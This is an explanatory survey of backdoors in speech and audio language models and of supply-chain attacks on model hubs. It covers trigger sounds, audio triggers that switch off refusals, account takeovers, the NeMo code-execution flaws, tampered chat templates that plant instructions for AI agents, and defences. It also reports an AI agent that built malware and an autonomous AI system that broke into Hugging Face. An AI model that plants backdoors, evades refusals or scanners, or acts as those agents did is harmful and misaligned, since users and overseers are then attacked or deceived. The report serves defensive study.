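The siren barely affected the encoder without the backdoor, so the failures came from the backdoor rather than the noise. When the siren was absent, the backdoored encoder was noticeably worse only at speaker identification, by five percentage points. WavLM gave similar results. Its word error rate rose from 11.4% without the siren to 98.7% with it.

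FAB lets an attacker disrupt a speech product but not choose its output. Someone who plays the siren during a call can make the transcript useless, but can't insert a request for a bank transfer. The effect on voice login is less clear, because an equal error rate of 31.3% describes only the threshold at which the system accepts 31.3% of impostors and rejects the same share of genuine users. A bank would choose its threshold using clean recordings, so the siren might mostly lock out customers or mostly let in impostors.

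A trigger this ordinary could also expose the attack, because real ambulances might set it off. Yun and colleagues therefore tried a beep followed by a bark. That sequence produced a word error rate of 81.9%, while either sound alone, or the two in the opposite order, left it below 15%. The longer trigger is somewhat weaker, but it gives the attacker more precise control over when it works.

The attack also worked over the air. The researchers played 204 recordings through a tablet's loudspeaker one metre from a laptop's microphone. The altered model's word error rate was 16.6% on clean speech, 80.7% when the tablet also played the siren, and 82.7% when a second loudspeaker played it. The siren was about as loud as the speech in this test, and it raised the error rate of the model without the backdoor from 15.3% to about 25%. Noise therefore explains a small part of the failure, and the backdoor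 explains most of it.

### What pruning, filtering and longer training achieved

Yun and colleagues tested three defences on transcription, including fine-pruning and input filtering. Fine-pruning removes neurons that seem to respond to the trigger and aren't needed for clean speech. Input filtering deletes some slices of each recording in the hope of breaking up the siren trigger.

| Defence | Word error rate, no siren | Word error rate, siren |
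|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| Remove 20% of neurons | 13.9% | 97.2% |
| Remove 40% of neurons | 17.9% | 85.6% |
| Remove 60% of neurons | 23.4% | 37.3% |
| Delete 20% of slices | 17.8% | 98.6% |
| Delete 40% of slices | 83.2% | 99.7% |

Heavy pruning weakened the attack but doubled the errors on ordinary speech, and filtering damaged the speech without weakening the attack.

Longer training was much better at removing the backdoor. The standard transcription model, fine-tuned with 25,000 updates on 10 hours of transcribed speech, kept it. Yun and colleagues then trained the whole model for 80,000 larger updates, which took about 12.8 times as long. With at least 80 hours of speech, this brought the word error rate on recordings with the siren below 20%. An attacker can partly compensate by planting the backdoor more thoroughly. Using 200 hours to plant it restored some of the attack's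 strength against customers with up to 60 hours, but not against those with more.

Yun and colleagues call this defence resource-intensive, but the computing may be affordable, given the $81 that Dang and Ngo spent. Obtaining enough transcribed speech is probably the bigger obstacle, and a company building an emotion recogniser may have only a few hours of labelled recordings. Developers also rarely train the whole encoder for tasks other than transcription.

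### Which part of an audio language model carries the backdoor?

An audio language model has more parts that could come from an unknown source. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) studied one with WavLM as the encoder, TinyLlama as the language model and a small adapter network (the connector) between them. They kept TinyLlama's original weights fixed and trained small add-ons to it instead.

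The trigger was the click of a typewriter key, as loud as the speech. For transcription, the researchers poisoned 5% of the recordings. They repeated the click throughout each one, because a single click was not enough to change a whole transcript, and replaced the transcript with "This is a malicious sentence." For emotion recognition, they poisoned 7.5% of the recordings by adding one click to each and labelling them "angry".

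The researchers then varied which parts were exposed to poisoned data. In the first group of tests below, any part not trained on poisoned data was a frozen copy from a clean model. In the second group, they took one part from the fully poisoned model, froze it and trained the other two on clean data. This imitates a developer who downloads one bad component.

| Setup | Attack success, transcription | Attack success, emotion |
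|---|---|---|
| All three parts trained on poisoned data | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| Only the encoder trained on poisoned data | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Only the connector trained on poisoned data | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| Only the language model trained on poisoned data | 0% | 57.1% |
| Poisoned encoder reused, the rest trained on clean data | 0% | 63.5% |
| Poisoned connector reused, the rest trained on clean data | 0% | 19.1% |
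| Poisoned language model reused, the rest trained on clean data | 0% | 17.2% |

The encoder can carry a backdoor almost by itself, but keeping it clean doesn't protect the system. When Fortier and colleagues froze a clean encoder and trained the other two parts on poisoned data, the attack still succeeded 91% of the time on both tasks.

Reusing a poisoned part was much less dangerous, and the attack clearly succeeded only when the encoder was reused for emotion recognition. The 17% and 19% in the last two rows may include ordinary mistakes, because even the clean model got about 39% of emotions wrong and some of those wrong answers would have been "angry".

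#### Why emotion recognition kept the backdoor

To find out where the attack on transcription failed, the researchers compared the model's internal vectors for each test recording with and without the click. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. At the poisoned encoder's output, the similarity was 0.62 for transcription and between 0.77 and 0.87 for the other tasks, so the click clearly changed the output. After the newly trained connector, the similarity rose to almost 1 for transcription but only to 0.93 for emotion, so part of the click's effect on emotion survived.

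Fortier and colleagues suggest that whether a backdoor survives training on clean speech depends on how badly the attacker's chosen output conflicts with the correct one. "This is a malicious sentence" is not a plausible transcript of someone reading a novel, so training on clean speech strongly favours the correct words. But a frightened voice can sound like an angry one. The model can learn the correct label from clean data while "angry" remains a plausible output for recordings that contain the trigger click.

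Two further tests, in which reusing a poisoned encoder also failed to change the speaker's apparent gender or age, fit this explanation. Gender recognition, like emotion recognition, chooses between fixed labels, so the difference can't simply be that labels are easier to attack than sentences.

The amount of clean data could also matter. The transcription model was retrained on a 360-hour collection of audiobooks, while the emotion model had only recordings of 91 actors repeating 12 sentences. Fortier and colleagues didn't test the two tasks with equal amounts of data, so the emotion backdoor might have faded with more training.

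The transcription result is also narrow, because an attack counted as successful only if the model output the exact malicious sentence. That sentence was not in the data used to train the new connector and the add-ons to TinyLlama. An attacker who only wanted to ruin the transcript would have had an easier task.

### Triggers that switch off refusals

Audio language models can also refuse requests, and attackers can target those refusals. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in the Noise*, planted backdoors that make a model answer harmful spoken questions it would normally refuse. The user may be the one who benefits, since they can add the trigger to their own recording without access to anyone else's microphone.

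Lin and colleagues built a set of 2,000 examples covering nine kinds of harm, including fraud, malware and physical violence. They used it to train three audio language models to refuse harmful questions. In 5% of the training examples, however, they added a trigger and replaced the refusal with an answer. They also added 1,000 ordinary helpful conversations to the training data. The table shows how often each trigger made the trained models answer a harmful question.

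| Trigger | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiniCPM-o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed speaking speed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Emotional voice | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Background noise | 82.0% | 98.0% | 86.0% |
| Accent | 34.3% | 40.7% | 78.2% |
| Changed volume | 6.2% | 5.2% | 3.4% |

Models backdoored with the speed, emotion or noise trigger still refused at least 97.9% of harmful questions when the trigger was absent. For the emotion trigger, poisoning 3% of the examples was enough for an attack success rate above 90% on all three models.

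Changing the volume hardly worked, which suggests that overall loudness has little effect on these models. Cai and colleagues' earlier attack on speaker recognition used loudness successfully, but it made the volume rise and fall during the recording, creating a pattern that a constant change lacks.

The accent trigger's success rate overstates its effect. On AdvBench, a separate public collection of harmful requests, the trigger succeeded 53% of the time on average. But the same models failed to refuse about 45% of those requests without the trigger, so the accent added only about eight percentage points. The speed trigger succeeded 99.4% of the time on AdvBench, and the models refused 98% of the requests without it.

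Lin and colleagues first tried a defence that keeps only the parts of a recording that contain speech. It cut the average success of the noise trigger from 88.7% to 1.3%, but the speed trigger still worked 83.3% of the time because the altered speed is part of the speech itself. The second defence, Fine-Mixing, combines the backdoored model's weights with those of a clean model. In Qwen2-Audio, it removed the emotion and noise backdoors, but the speed trigger still worked 65% of the time. In MiniCPM-o, the noise trigger worked 92.8% of the time, more than before the defence. After Fine-Mixing, Qwen2.5-Omni gave irrelevant answers and refused no more than 22% of harmful questions.

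Fine-Mixing also requires a clean version of the same model. A customer who has one might do better to use it and repeat any fine-tuning they need.

### Does a customer's own fine-tuning remove the backdoor?

Ordinary fine-tuning does not directly target a backdoor. Suppose a pretrained command recogniser has learned to output "stop" whenever a recording contains a click. The customer's clean recordings contain no click, so the rule causes no errors for training to correct. The backdoor disappears only if training happens to change the weights it depends on.

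In small models, fine-tuning on clean recordings may not remove a backdoor. In *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025) fine-tuned command recognisers with three different backdoors on a set of clean recordings 5% the size of the original training set. Two of the backdoors still worked at least 99% of the time, and the third worked 72% of the time. The researchers had noticed that neurons involved in a backdoor tend to have larger gradients on clean speech. When they added a penalty for large gradients to the loss, the success rates fell to between 0.2% and 16%, while accuracy on clean recordings was at most about two percentage points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

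The table compares this result with the others. The last column shows what the trigger could still do afterwards.

| Study | Task | Weights updated | Clean data | Effect of the trigger after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Keyword spotting | Whole classifier | 5% of the training set | 72–100% attack success |
| Yun and colleagues | Speaker identification | Small model on top of a fixed encoder | A standard public dataset | Accuracy falls to 0.7% |
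| Yun and colleagues | Transcription | HuBERT's usual recipe, 25,000 updates | 10 hours | 98.4% word error rate |
| Yun and colleagues | Transcription | Whole model, 80,000 larger updates | 80–100 hours | Word error rate below 20% |
| Fortier and colleagues | Transcription | Connector and language-model add-ons | 360 hours | 0% attack success |
| Fortier and colleagues | Emotion recognition | Connector and language-model add-ons | 91 actors, 12 sentences, less the test recordings | 63.5% attack success |
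| Krčo and colleagues | Transcription with Whisper-medium | Main text does not specify | Parliamentary speeches | At most 2.3% attack success |
| Krčo and colleagues | Transcription with Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Main text does not specify | Parliamentary speeches | 19–46% attack success |

Yun and colleagues found that a backdoor in the encoder ruined transcription even after fine-tuning, while Fortier and colleagues found that one disappeared even though they never changed the poisoned encoder. These findings are compatible because the two backdoors do different things. Yun and colleagues' backdoor, FAB, removes most of the information about the words, and later layers cannot recover it. Fortier and colleagues' encoder still passed on the words along with the effect of the click, so a newly trained connector could use the words and ignore the click's effect.

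The number of weights updated doesn't alone determine whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor either. Zhou and colleagues could change the whole classifier, but the model already handled clean recordings like theirs well, so training had little to correct. Fine-tuning on parliamentary speeches nearly eliminated the speaker-activated backdoor in Whisper-medium. The speeches were new to the altered model and it made many mistakes on them, which probably forced larger changes. The same speeches removed much less of the backdoor from Qwen2.5-Omni, and the experiments don't show why.

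#### Small add-ons change less

Many customers fine-tune large models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. For a layer with weights *W*, the result is

*W*′ = *W* + *sBA*

where *B* and *A* are two narrow matrices and *s* is a scaling factor. A layer with 1,280 inputs and 1,280 outputs has about 1.6 million weights. If *B* and *A* have a width of eight, the customer trains only 20,480 numbers, or 1.25% as many. Any backdoor in *W* is still there, and the correction has to outweigh it.

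Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, worked out how strong the correction must be in a simplified model with one layer. The correct answer wins on an input with the trigger once *s* exceeds

*s*\* = (*ρ*(backdoor) / *ρ*(correction)) × (*σ*(*W*) / *σ*(*BA*))

Here *ρ*(backdoor) measures how strongly the trigger pushes the original layer towards the attacker's answer. *ρ*(correction) measures how well the correction supports the right answer, minus how much the trigger disturbs it. Each *σ* is the most that a matrix can stretch an input. If *ρ*(backdoor) is 0.2, *ρ*(correction) is 0.4, and the original weights can stretch an input 40 times as much as the correction can, then *s* must be greater than 20, while common settings are around 1 or 2.

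Luong and Chen found that *σ*(*BA*) was far smaller than *σ*(*W*) in the two text models they examined. The gap is wider when the model already does the customer's task fairly well, because training then needs only a small correction. They propose a modified method that strengthens the correction and steers it away from the patterns already in *W*. Their experiments support the general explanation, but because they used text, they don't show how often LoRA would leave a backdoor in a speech model.

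#### What a customer can conclude

Customers should assume that a backdoor like FAB would survive if they keep a downloaded encoder fixed and train only a small model on top, or if they fine-tune on only a few hours of speech. For transcription, training the whole model on 80 hours or more is much more likely to help against the backdoor. Google's 100-hour minimum for custom speech is in a similar range, but none of these studies tested Google's models.

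Even when fine-tuning removes the backdoor, a customer who doesn't know the trigger can't confirm that it is gone. Results on clean speech looked good whether or not the backdoor remained.

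## Malicious model files and stolen publisher accounts

Yun and colleagues assumed that an attacker would upload an altered speech encoder to a model hub and wait for developers to choose it. An attacker who can replace a model that developers already use doesn't have to wait. The replacement could happen at several points between the publisher and the customer's running service.

A publisher uploads a model to a hub such as Hugging Face under a name that combines the account name and the model name, such as hexgrad/Kokoro-82M. Cloud catalogues link to that name or copy the model's files, and other developers convert the files or pack them into containers. A customer's software fetches the model by name, sometimes every time it starts. An attacker could steal the publisher's account, register a name the publisher has given up, break into the hub or tamper with one of the copies. The storage-name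 flaws in Vertex AI also gave attackers an opportunity while a customer was uploading a model to the cloud.

A replaced model can contain hostile code that runs when a program loads the file. The attacker then has the same access to the machine as that program, and may be able to steal passwords or recordings. A replaced model can also load normally and contain no hostile code, but have weights that make it give wrong answers. Malware scanners are unlikely to detect this kind of change because they look for hostile code.

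### How researchers took over Kokoro's account

In November 2026, security researchers showed how easily someone could replace Kokoro-82M, a popular speech synthesis model with 82 million weights and more than 50 voices. Google, NVIDIA and Intel support it in their tools, and AMD and AWS have published instructions for using it. It had more than 180 million downloads and was gaining almost 13 million a month, according to *Google, NVIDIA и Intel используют инструменты с Kokoro* (Antipov, 2026).

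Kokoro's publisher, who goes by Hexgrad, last updated the model in April 2025. A public file about donations mentioned the domain hexgrad.com, which Hexgrad no longer used. A team led by the researcher Alon Hertz registered the expired domain and got into Hexgrad's account through Hugging Face's ordinary password reset. Hugging Face's systems did not flag the change of owner as suspicious. Hertz disclosed the takeover on 17 November.

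The team could now have published any file as an official Kokoro update. Kokoro's model card, which Codesota's *Kokoro v1.0* reproduces, warned users about fake websites with "kokoro" in their addresses. That warning would not have helped, because the files would have come from the genuine repository.

In a separate test on their own computer, the researchers changed Kokoro's weights so that the model spoke different words from those in the input text. This took 87 seconds on an ordinary gaming graphics card. They did not change the application, the voice file, the configuration or the code. They never uploaded the altered weights to Kokoro's repository, and Antipov found no reports of a tampered Kokoro in circulation. Hertz told Hugging Face about the problem, but the company had not replied publicly by the time he published his account.

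The researchers demonstrated the takeover and the altered speech but did not send a poisoned model to Kokoro's users. They tested another account and found that Hugging Face may fail to detect such a change. Antipov gives no success rate and no measure of how the altered model read other text, so it is harder to judge how well the model would have hidden its behaviour. The largest Whisper model has about 18 times as many weights as Kokoro and would probably take longer to alter.

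Tampering with speech synthesis can be harder to spot in a log than tampering with speech recognition, because a synthesiser's log would normally contain the input text, which the tampering doesn't change. Suppose a bank's telephone service sends the model "your payment of 50 pounds is due on Friday", and the model says "500 pounds". The log still has the right amount, so the bank would have to check the audio. A blind customer who relies on a screen reader would have no easy way to compare the speech with the text.

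The model has fewer users than its 180 million downloads suggest. Hexgrad had not changed it for a year and a half, so people who already had it gained nothing by downloading it again. Many of the 13 million monthly downloads probably come from automated systems that fetch the same files repeatedly. Those systems would also have been the first to download a replacement, unless their owners had set them to use a specific version. At 13 million downloads a month, a malicious file left up for one day could have been downloaded about 430,000 times.

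Altered files can also reach users through copies of the model. Hidayat (2026), in *Local, CPU-Friendly, High-Quality TTS (Text-to-Speech) with Kokoro*, runs the model from a container that another developer publishes with the voices already inside. Such a container would stay clean until its maintainer rebuilt it with altered files, but it could then remain dangerous after Hexgrad's repository was clean again. Companies also sell access to Kokoro through APIs, for less than a dollar per million characters in April 2025, and their customers could hear the altered speech without downloading the model.

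### Registering an abandoned name

An attacker can take over a publisher's name without breaking into the account if the publisher has deleted it. Unit 42 found that anyone can register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. The new owner can then upload a model with the same name as the old one, and any software that still requests the model by that name will download the new owner's file.

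If a publisher deletes its account along with its models, requests for those models fail, and somebody will probably investigate. But a publisher can also transfer its models to another account before deleting its own, for example after a company takeover. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so customers' software keeps working. If an attacker registers the old name and recreates the model there, the redirect stops and customers receive the attacker's version. They never see an error, so they have no reason to check the name in their code.

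Unit 42 tested this on two large cloud platforms. Google's Model Garden lets Vertex AI customers deploy many models directly from Hugging Face, and marks those Google has verified as deployable. The researchers found several verified models whose publishers no longer existed. They registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that would give them remote control of the machine running it. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, the code ran and gave them access to a container with limited reach inside Google's cloud.

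They repeated the experiment with a model from Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry catalogue. This time they gained the permissions of the machine serving the model, which gave them initial access to the customer's Azure environment. They removed the hostile code from both models after the tests.

These tests used hostile code because remote control of a machine is easy to demonstrate. A backdoor only in the model's weights would have caused nothing unusual on the serving machine.

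Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment. These measures should stop the attack on Vertex AI, but they would not have detected the Kokoro takeover, because Hexgrad's account never disappeared. Unit 42 also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but still considers the method a threat to anyone who fetches models by name alone. It found thousands of open-source projects that refer to names an attacker could register, and vulnerable models on Kaggle, Google's data science site. Some of the names were in example notebooks and default settings, where a developer might not think to look.

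### Files that run code when a program loads them

Pickle files can run code because each one contains a small program that rebuilds the saved model. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, now loads only the weights by default. If a user turns pickle loading on, PyTorch limits it to an approved list of functions. Hugging Face's safetensors format goes further and stores only the weights and a block of descriptive data. These changes make the weights file much safer, as Unit 42 explains in a separate report, but a model usually comes with other files that can still do harm.

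Some models have designs that the Transformers library doesn't include, so their publishers supply the missing Python code. Users have to allow this code to run by enabling the "trust_remote_code" setting. If they do, it runs before the program reads any weights, so a safe weights format doesn't protect them from malicious code.

Attackers used this option in November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company JFrog into a fake version of Meta's language model Llama. The fake's configuration pointed to Python files that stole passwords and keys. An AI agent had built the fake, and it leaked its own secrets first when it tested the fake on its own machine. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories on the day the first one appeared, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

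Leaving the setting off helps, but this protection depends on the library working correctly. In June, *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported a flaw in Transformers itself that could let a malicious model run code and expose credentials. Speech developers use the same library to run Whisper.

#### The flaw in NVIDIA's speech library

Unit 42 found that configuration files, which mostly contain settings such as the number of layers, could be used to run code in NeMo, the NVIDIA library that many developers use for speech models. A NeMo file is an archive with the weights in one file and the settings in another. The settings name the model's components, and NeMo passed those names to Hydra, an open-source tool that builds the components. Hydra accepts the name of any Python function, and NeMo did not check the names before passing them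 on. Someone who edited the settings could therefore run their own code as soon as a user loaded the model.

The flaw had probably existed since 2020. In January 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 700 models in NeMo's format, including Parakeet, the recogniser in which Krčo and colleagues planted a voice-activated backdoor. As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious files that used the flaw.

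NVIDIA fixed the flaw in NeMo 2.3.2. NeMo now looks up each name in the settings and checks whether the object it refers to belongs to an approved package. Hydra's developers have written a list of forbidden names, which is a weaker check because an attacker can often reach a forbidden function under a different name.

Updating NeMo to version 2.3.2 is no longer enough, because OSV's *CVE-2025-33253*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes another flaw that can let an attacker run code in every version before 2.6.1. OSV's *GHSA-m4jw-wgmf-889x* (2026), published in March, records a flaw in loading checkpoints with a severity of 7.8 out of 10. In July, Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) described a flaw in how NeMo reads checkpoints, for which NVIDIA has issued an update. A speech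 team that last updated NeMo in 2025 would still be at risk.

A fully updated version of NeMo would still load a backdoored Parakeet model. The updates prevent a model file from running hostile code, but they don't check whether the model transcribes speech correctly.

Unit 42 found flaws similar to NVIDIA's in libraries from Salesforce and Apple, both of which store weights in safetensors. In October 2025 the researchers counted more than 100 Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, and almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way. Each of these libraries has to check what it passes to Hydra, although using Hydra doesn't in itself make a library vulnerable.

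### Attacks on Hugging Face in 2026

The Kokoro takeover was a demonstration, but criminals also used Hugging Face to distribute malware in 2026. None of the incidents below targeted speech models or involved a backdoor in the weights.

In May, a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated an OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to run a script, which downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. Users ran the script themselves, so the attackers did not need a flaw in any library.

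The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, concludes that these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. The number of people who ran the script is unknown and could be a tiny fraction of 244,000. The false popularity still mattered because developers often use download counts to choose between unfamiliar models.

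#### Five malicious repositories among 3.27 million

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that a November scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. The headline refers to victims, but Düzgün explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The same person may have downloaded a model several times.

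All five were language models in GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers. The attackers had tampered with the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model receives. In three of the models, the phrase "What is" made the template add a hidden instruction for AI agents to download and run a script. The instruction could harm a user only if an agent had permission to run commands.

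The other two models, from an account named Mir2k, had a Windows remote-control program attached to the end of the file. Software that loads GGUF files ignores anything after the weights, so the program did nothing by itself. On 26 November, Mir2k changed the templates to make the models begin every answer with a command that would unpack and start the program. A user still had to copy and run that command.

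ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads to these two models. Copies downloaded before 26 November contained the hidden program but not the template that led users to it. The downloads were counted on 27 November, so most of those copies probably lacked the template, and the number of infections could be very small.

Five in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but the share of unsafe models on the hub could be higher. The scan found malicious chat templates and hidden programs in GGUF files. It would have missed an altered speech encoder and the fake repositories that Hugging Face had already disabled.

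By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. One of the files was still available that day from Ollama, another service for downloading models, where its page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) confirmed from the file's fingerprint that it was identical to the malicious original. A tampered copy of Kokoro could likewise have remained available elsewhere after its removal from Hugging Face.

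#### When an attacker gets into the hub

The July break-in was potentially more serious because it reached Hugging Face's own systems. The attacker, an autonomous AI system, uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine that processes datasets for the site. It then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face's investigators used other AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions.

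Hugging Face did not initially know which model was behind the attack. *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (CBS News, 2026) later attributed it to a model that OpenAI was testing. At the end of July, *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that researchers considered the attack noisy and preventable.

Hugging Face found that the attacker had accessed some internal datasets and credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with public models, and its checks of its own software packages and containers found no problems, so there is no reason to think the break-in changed any speech model. But an attacker with enough access to a hub could replace a model without access to the publisher's account, and the publisher could not prevent this, even with a strong password.

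### What a malware scanner can see

A scanner can examine a model file without running it. What it should look for depends on where the attacker has hidden something.

| Location of the tampering | What causes the harm | What a scanner can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | Loading the file | Calls to functions that a model doesn't need |
| Python code supplied with the model | Loading the model with remote code allowed | Known malware or suspicious commands |
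| Configuration file | Loading the model with a vulnerable library | Names of functions that don't belong in a model |
| Chat template | Using the model in a conversation | Hidden instructions or commands |
| Data after the end of the weights | A separate command that extracts and runs it | A file longer than its header requires |
| Weights | Ordinary use, or a trigger | No recognisable sign |

Scanners cover these places unevenly. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-EXDIR-101* describes a check for suspicious function names in NeMo and safetensors metadata. Yet in January, Unit 42 reported that Hugging Face neither flagged files in these formats as potentially unsafe nor made their metadata easy to inspect. In the November campaign that JFrog investigated, Hugging Face gave no warning about the AI agent's second model, even though it contained no weights, which should have looked odd.

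Attackers also adapt to scanners. Mir2k compressed the program hidden in one of its models, which removed the patterns that antivirus software recognises. The other model had about half a megabyte of filler after the program, enough to defeat a scanner that reads only the last few kilobytes. Comparing each file's length with the length given in its header would expose both. Düzgün offers a tool that finds such hidden data and rebuilds the file without it. The tool leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them would remain.

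A problem in a model file can go undetected because nobody has scanned the file. *hexgrad / Kokoro-82M*, a 2025 log for Kokoro from the security company Protect AI, marks some early versions "Never scanned".

Weights are harder to check because they are only numbers. Researchers showed in 2021 that malware can be hidden in their last binary digits, but another program has to extract and run it. A backdoor needs no other program because it works through the same multiplications and additions as the rest of the model, and no single weight is wrong by itself. Fine-tuning Kokoro for a new accent and training it to say false words would produce valid files with the same design and about the same size.

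A scanner can detect that the weights have changed by comparing the file's fingerprint with that of a trusted copy. The comparison doesn't show whether the change was an improvement or an attack, because any legitimate update also changes the fingerprint. It is useful only if the trusted fingerprint comes from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. A customer who had recorded the fingerprint of Kokoro's April 2025 weights would have noticed a replacement in November 2026, but a new customer who took both the file and its fingerprint from the stolen account would have found that they matched.

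## Detecting and removing backdoors in speech models

A defender's options for finding a backdoor in a speech model depend on what they can access. A company that trains its own model can inspect the training data, and a company that downloads a checkpoint can study the weights. A customer of a fixed prediction API sees only the audio they send and the answers they get back.

### Checking the training data

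Volunteers found many of the altered clips in the poisoning experiments natural, so listening to the recordings can miss them. The labels are a better clue, because an attacker who relabels "go" as "stop" creates a mismatch between the sound and the label, whatever the trigger is. A defender can run every clip through a recogniser trained on other data and listen only to the clips where its output differs from the label.

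Suppose 200 clips in a set of 20,000 are falsely labelled "stop", and the independent recogniser is right 98% of the time. It will disagree with about 196 of the false labels and 396 of the correct ones. Someone then has to listen to 592 clips, about a third of them poisoned, instead of all 20,000. The check does not detect clean-label attacks, because the poisoned clips in those attacks have correct labels.

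Two older methods, activation clustering and spectral signatures, look for the trigger's effect on a model instead. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and examines the features it computes for the clips in each class. Both methods assume that the features of poisoned clips are separate from those of genuine clips, as Cai and colleagues found when they plotted the features of a backdoored command recogniser.

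Activation clustering divides each class into two groups with k-means and treats the odd one out, usually the smaller, as suspect. Spectral signatures looks for the direction *v* in which the features of a class vary most, and gives each clip *x* a score:

score(*x*) = ((Φ(*x*) − *μ*) · *v*)²

Here Φ(*x*) is the clip's features and *μ* is the class average. The defender removes the clips with the highest scores and trains again.

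In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification*, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with one of their own. They added a quiet clap to 5,407 clips of miscellaneous words and relabelled them "left". Their method first trains a network without using the labels, so a false label can't move a clip towards the wrong class. Two copies of the network process the same clip with different noise and echoes, and one copy learns to match the other's output. K-means then sorts the clips into 1,000 clusters, and the defender discards any clip whose label differs from the most common label in its cluster. An optional second round uses the remaining clips to improve the features, then clusters everything again.

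| Filter | Poisoned clips removed | Honest clips removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Activation clustering | 4.2% | 24.4% | 99.3% |
| Spectral signatures | 70.3% | 43.3% | 99.5% |
| Clustering without labels | 99.6% | 7.4% | 1.7% |
| The same, with a second round | 99.7% | 5.5% | 0.3% |

This test was hard for the older methods because the poisoned clips in the "left" class outnumbered the 3,577 genuine ones. A method that looks for a small, odd group would tend to remove the genuine clips instead. Thebaud and colleagues note that both methods had worked against smaller amounts of poison.

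Spectral signatures removed 70% of the poisoned clips but did not stop the attack, because about 1,600 remained and a few dozen are enough to make it work. When the trigger was a bark, the new method removed 97.6% of the poisoned clips, but the remaining 130 or so still gave the attacker a 22% success rate.

The new method also failed when the clap was played at half volume instead of a tenth, removing only 0.02% of the poisoned clips. The louder clap probably dominated the features, so the poisoned clips formed clusters of their own. Every clip in such a cluster has the label "left", and the filter keeps clips that have their cluster's majority label. An attacker who knows about this filter could therefore evade it by turning up the volume, although a loud clap is easier for a person to notice.

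### Why multitask models hide poisoned examples

Many newer speech models learn several tasks at once, which weakens the assumption that poisoned examples separate from clean ones. Fortier and colleagues tested activation clustering on their audio language model, which transcribes speech and also reports the speaker's emotion, gender and age. They took the encoder's output for each example in the attacked class, reduced it to 20 numbers, and used k-means to divide the examples into two clusters.

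Transcription has no classes, so 500 poisoned recordings were mixed with 10,000 clean ones. For age, where the attacker's target was 25, speakers aged 18 to 32 were grouped together.

K-means with two clusters failed to isolate the poisoned data in any of the four tasks. For transcription, emotion and age, it mostly separated men from women. An encoder that has to recognise gender represents it strongly, and k-means splits the data along its largest difference, so it missed the smaller difference made by the typewriter click.

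With four clusters, the poisoned examples fell into one cluster for every task. But the researchers found that number by trial and error, using their knowledge of which examples were poisoned. A defender without that knowledge would have to choose both the number of clusters and the right cluster. In the emotion data, 84% of one cluster was people saying "It's eleven o'clock", a harmless pattern that looks as suspicious as a backdoor.

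A defender could try to remove the effects of gender and wording before clustering, but would have to know which other properties the encoder represents. The label check doesn't have this problem because it only compares the label with the sound.

### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

A customer with a downloaded checkpoint can try to work out the trigger from the model itself. The best-known method, Neural Cleanse, comes from image recognition. It assumes that in a backdoored model, an unusually small change to any input is enough to produce one particular label.

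For a command recogniser, the defender would start with one label, such as "stop", and a set of clean recordings. A search program then looks for a pattern Δ and a mask *m*, which sets where and how strongly to apply the pattern, that make this total as small as possible:

Σ *L*(*F*((1 − *m*)*x* + *m*Δ), "stop") + *λ*‖*m*‖

The first part is small when the pattern makes the model classify all the recordings as "stop". The second part penalises large masks, with *λ* setting how much size matters. The defender repeats the search for every label and compares the sizes of the resulting masks:

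anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

If the median size is 50 and the typical distance from it is 5, a mask of size 20 for "stop" has an index of about 4. The usual threshold is 2, so the defender would suspect "stop". They could then add the recovered pattern to clean recordings, keep the correct labels and retrain the model to ignore the pattern.

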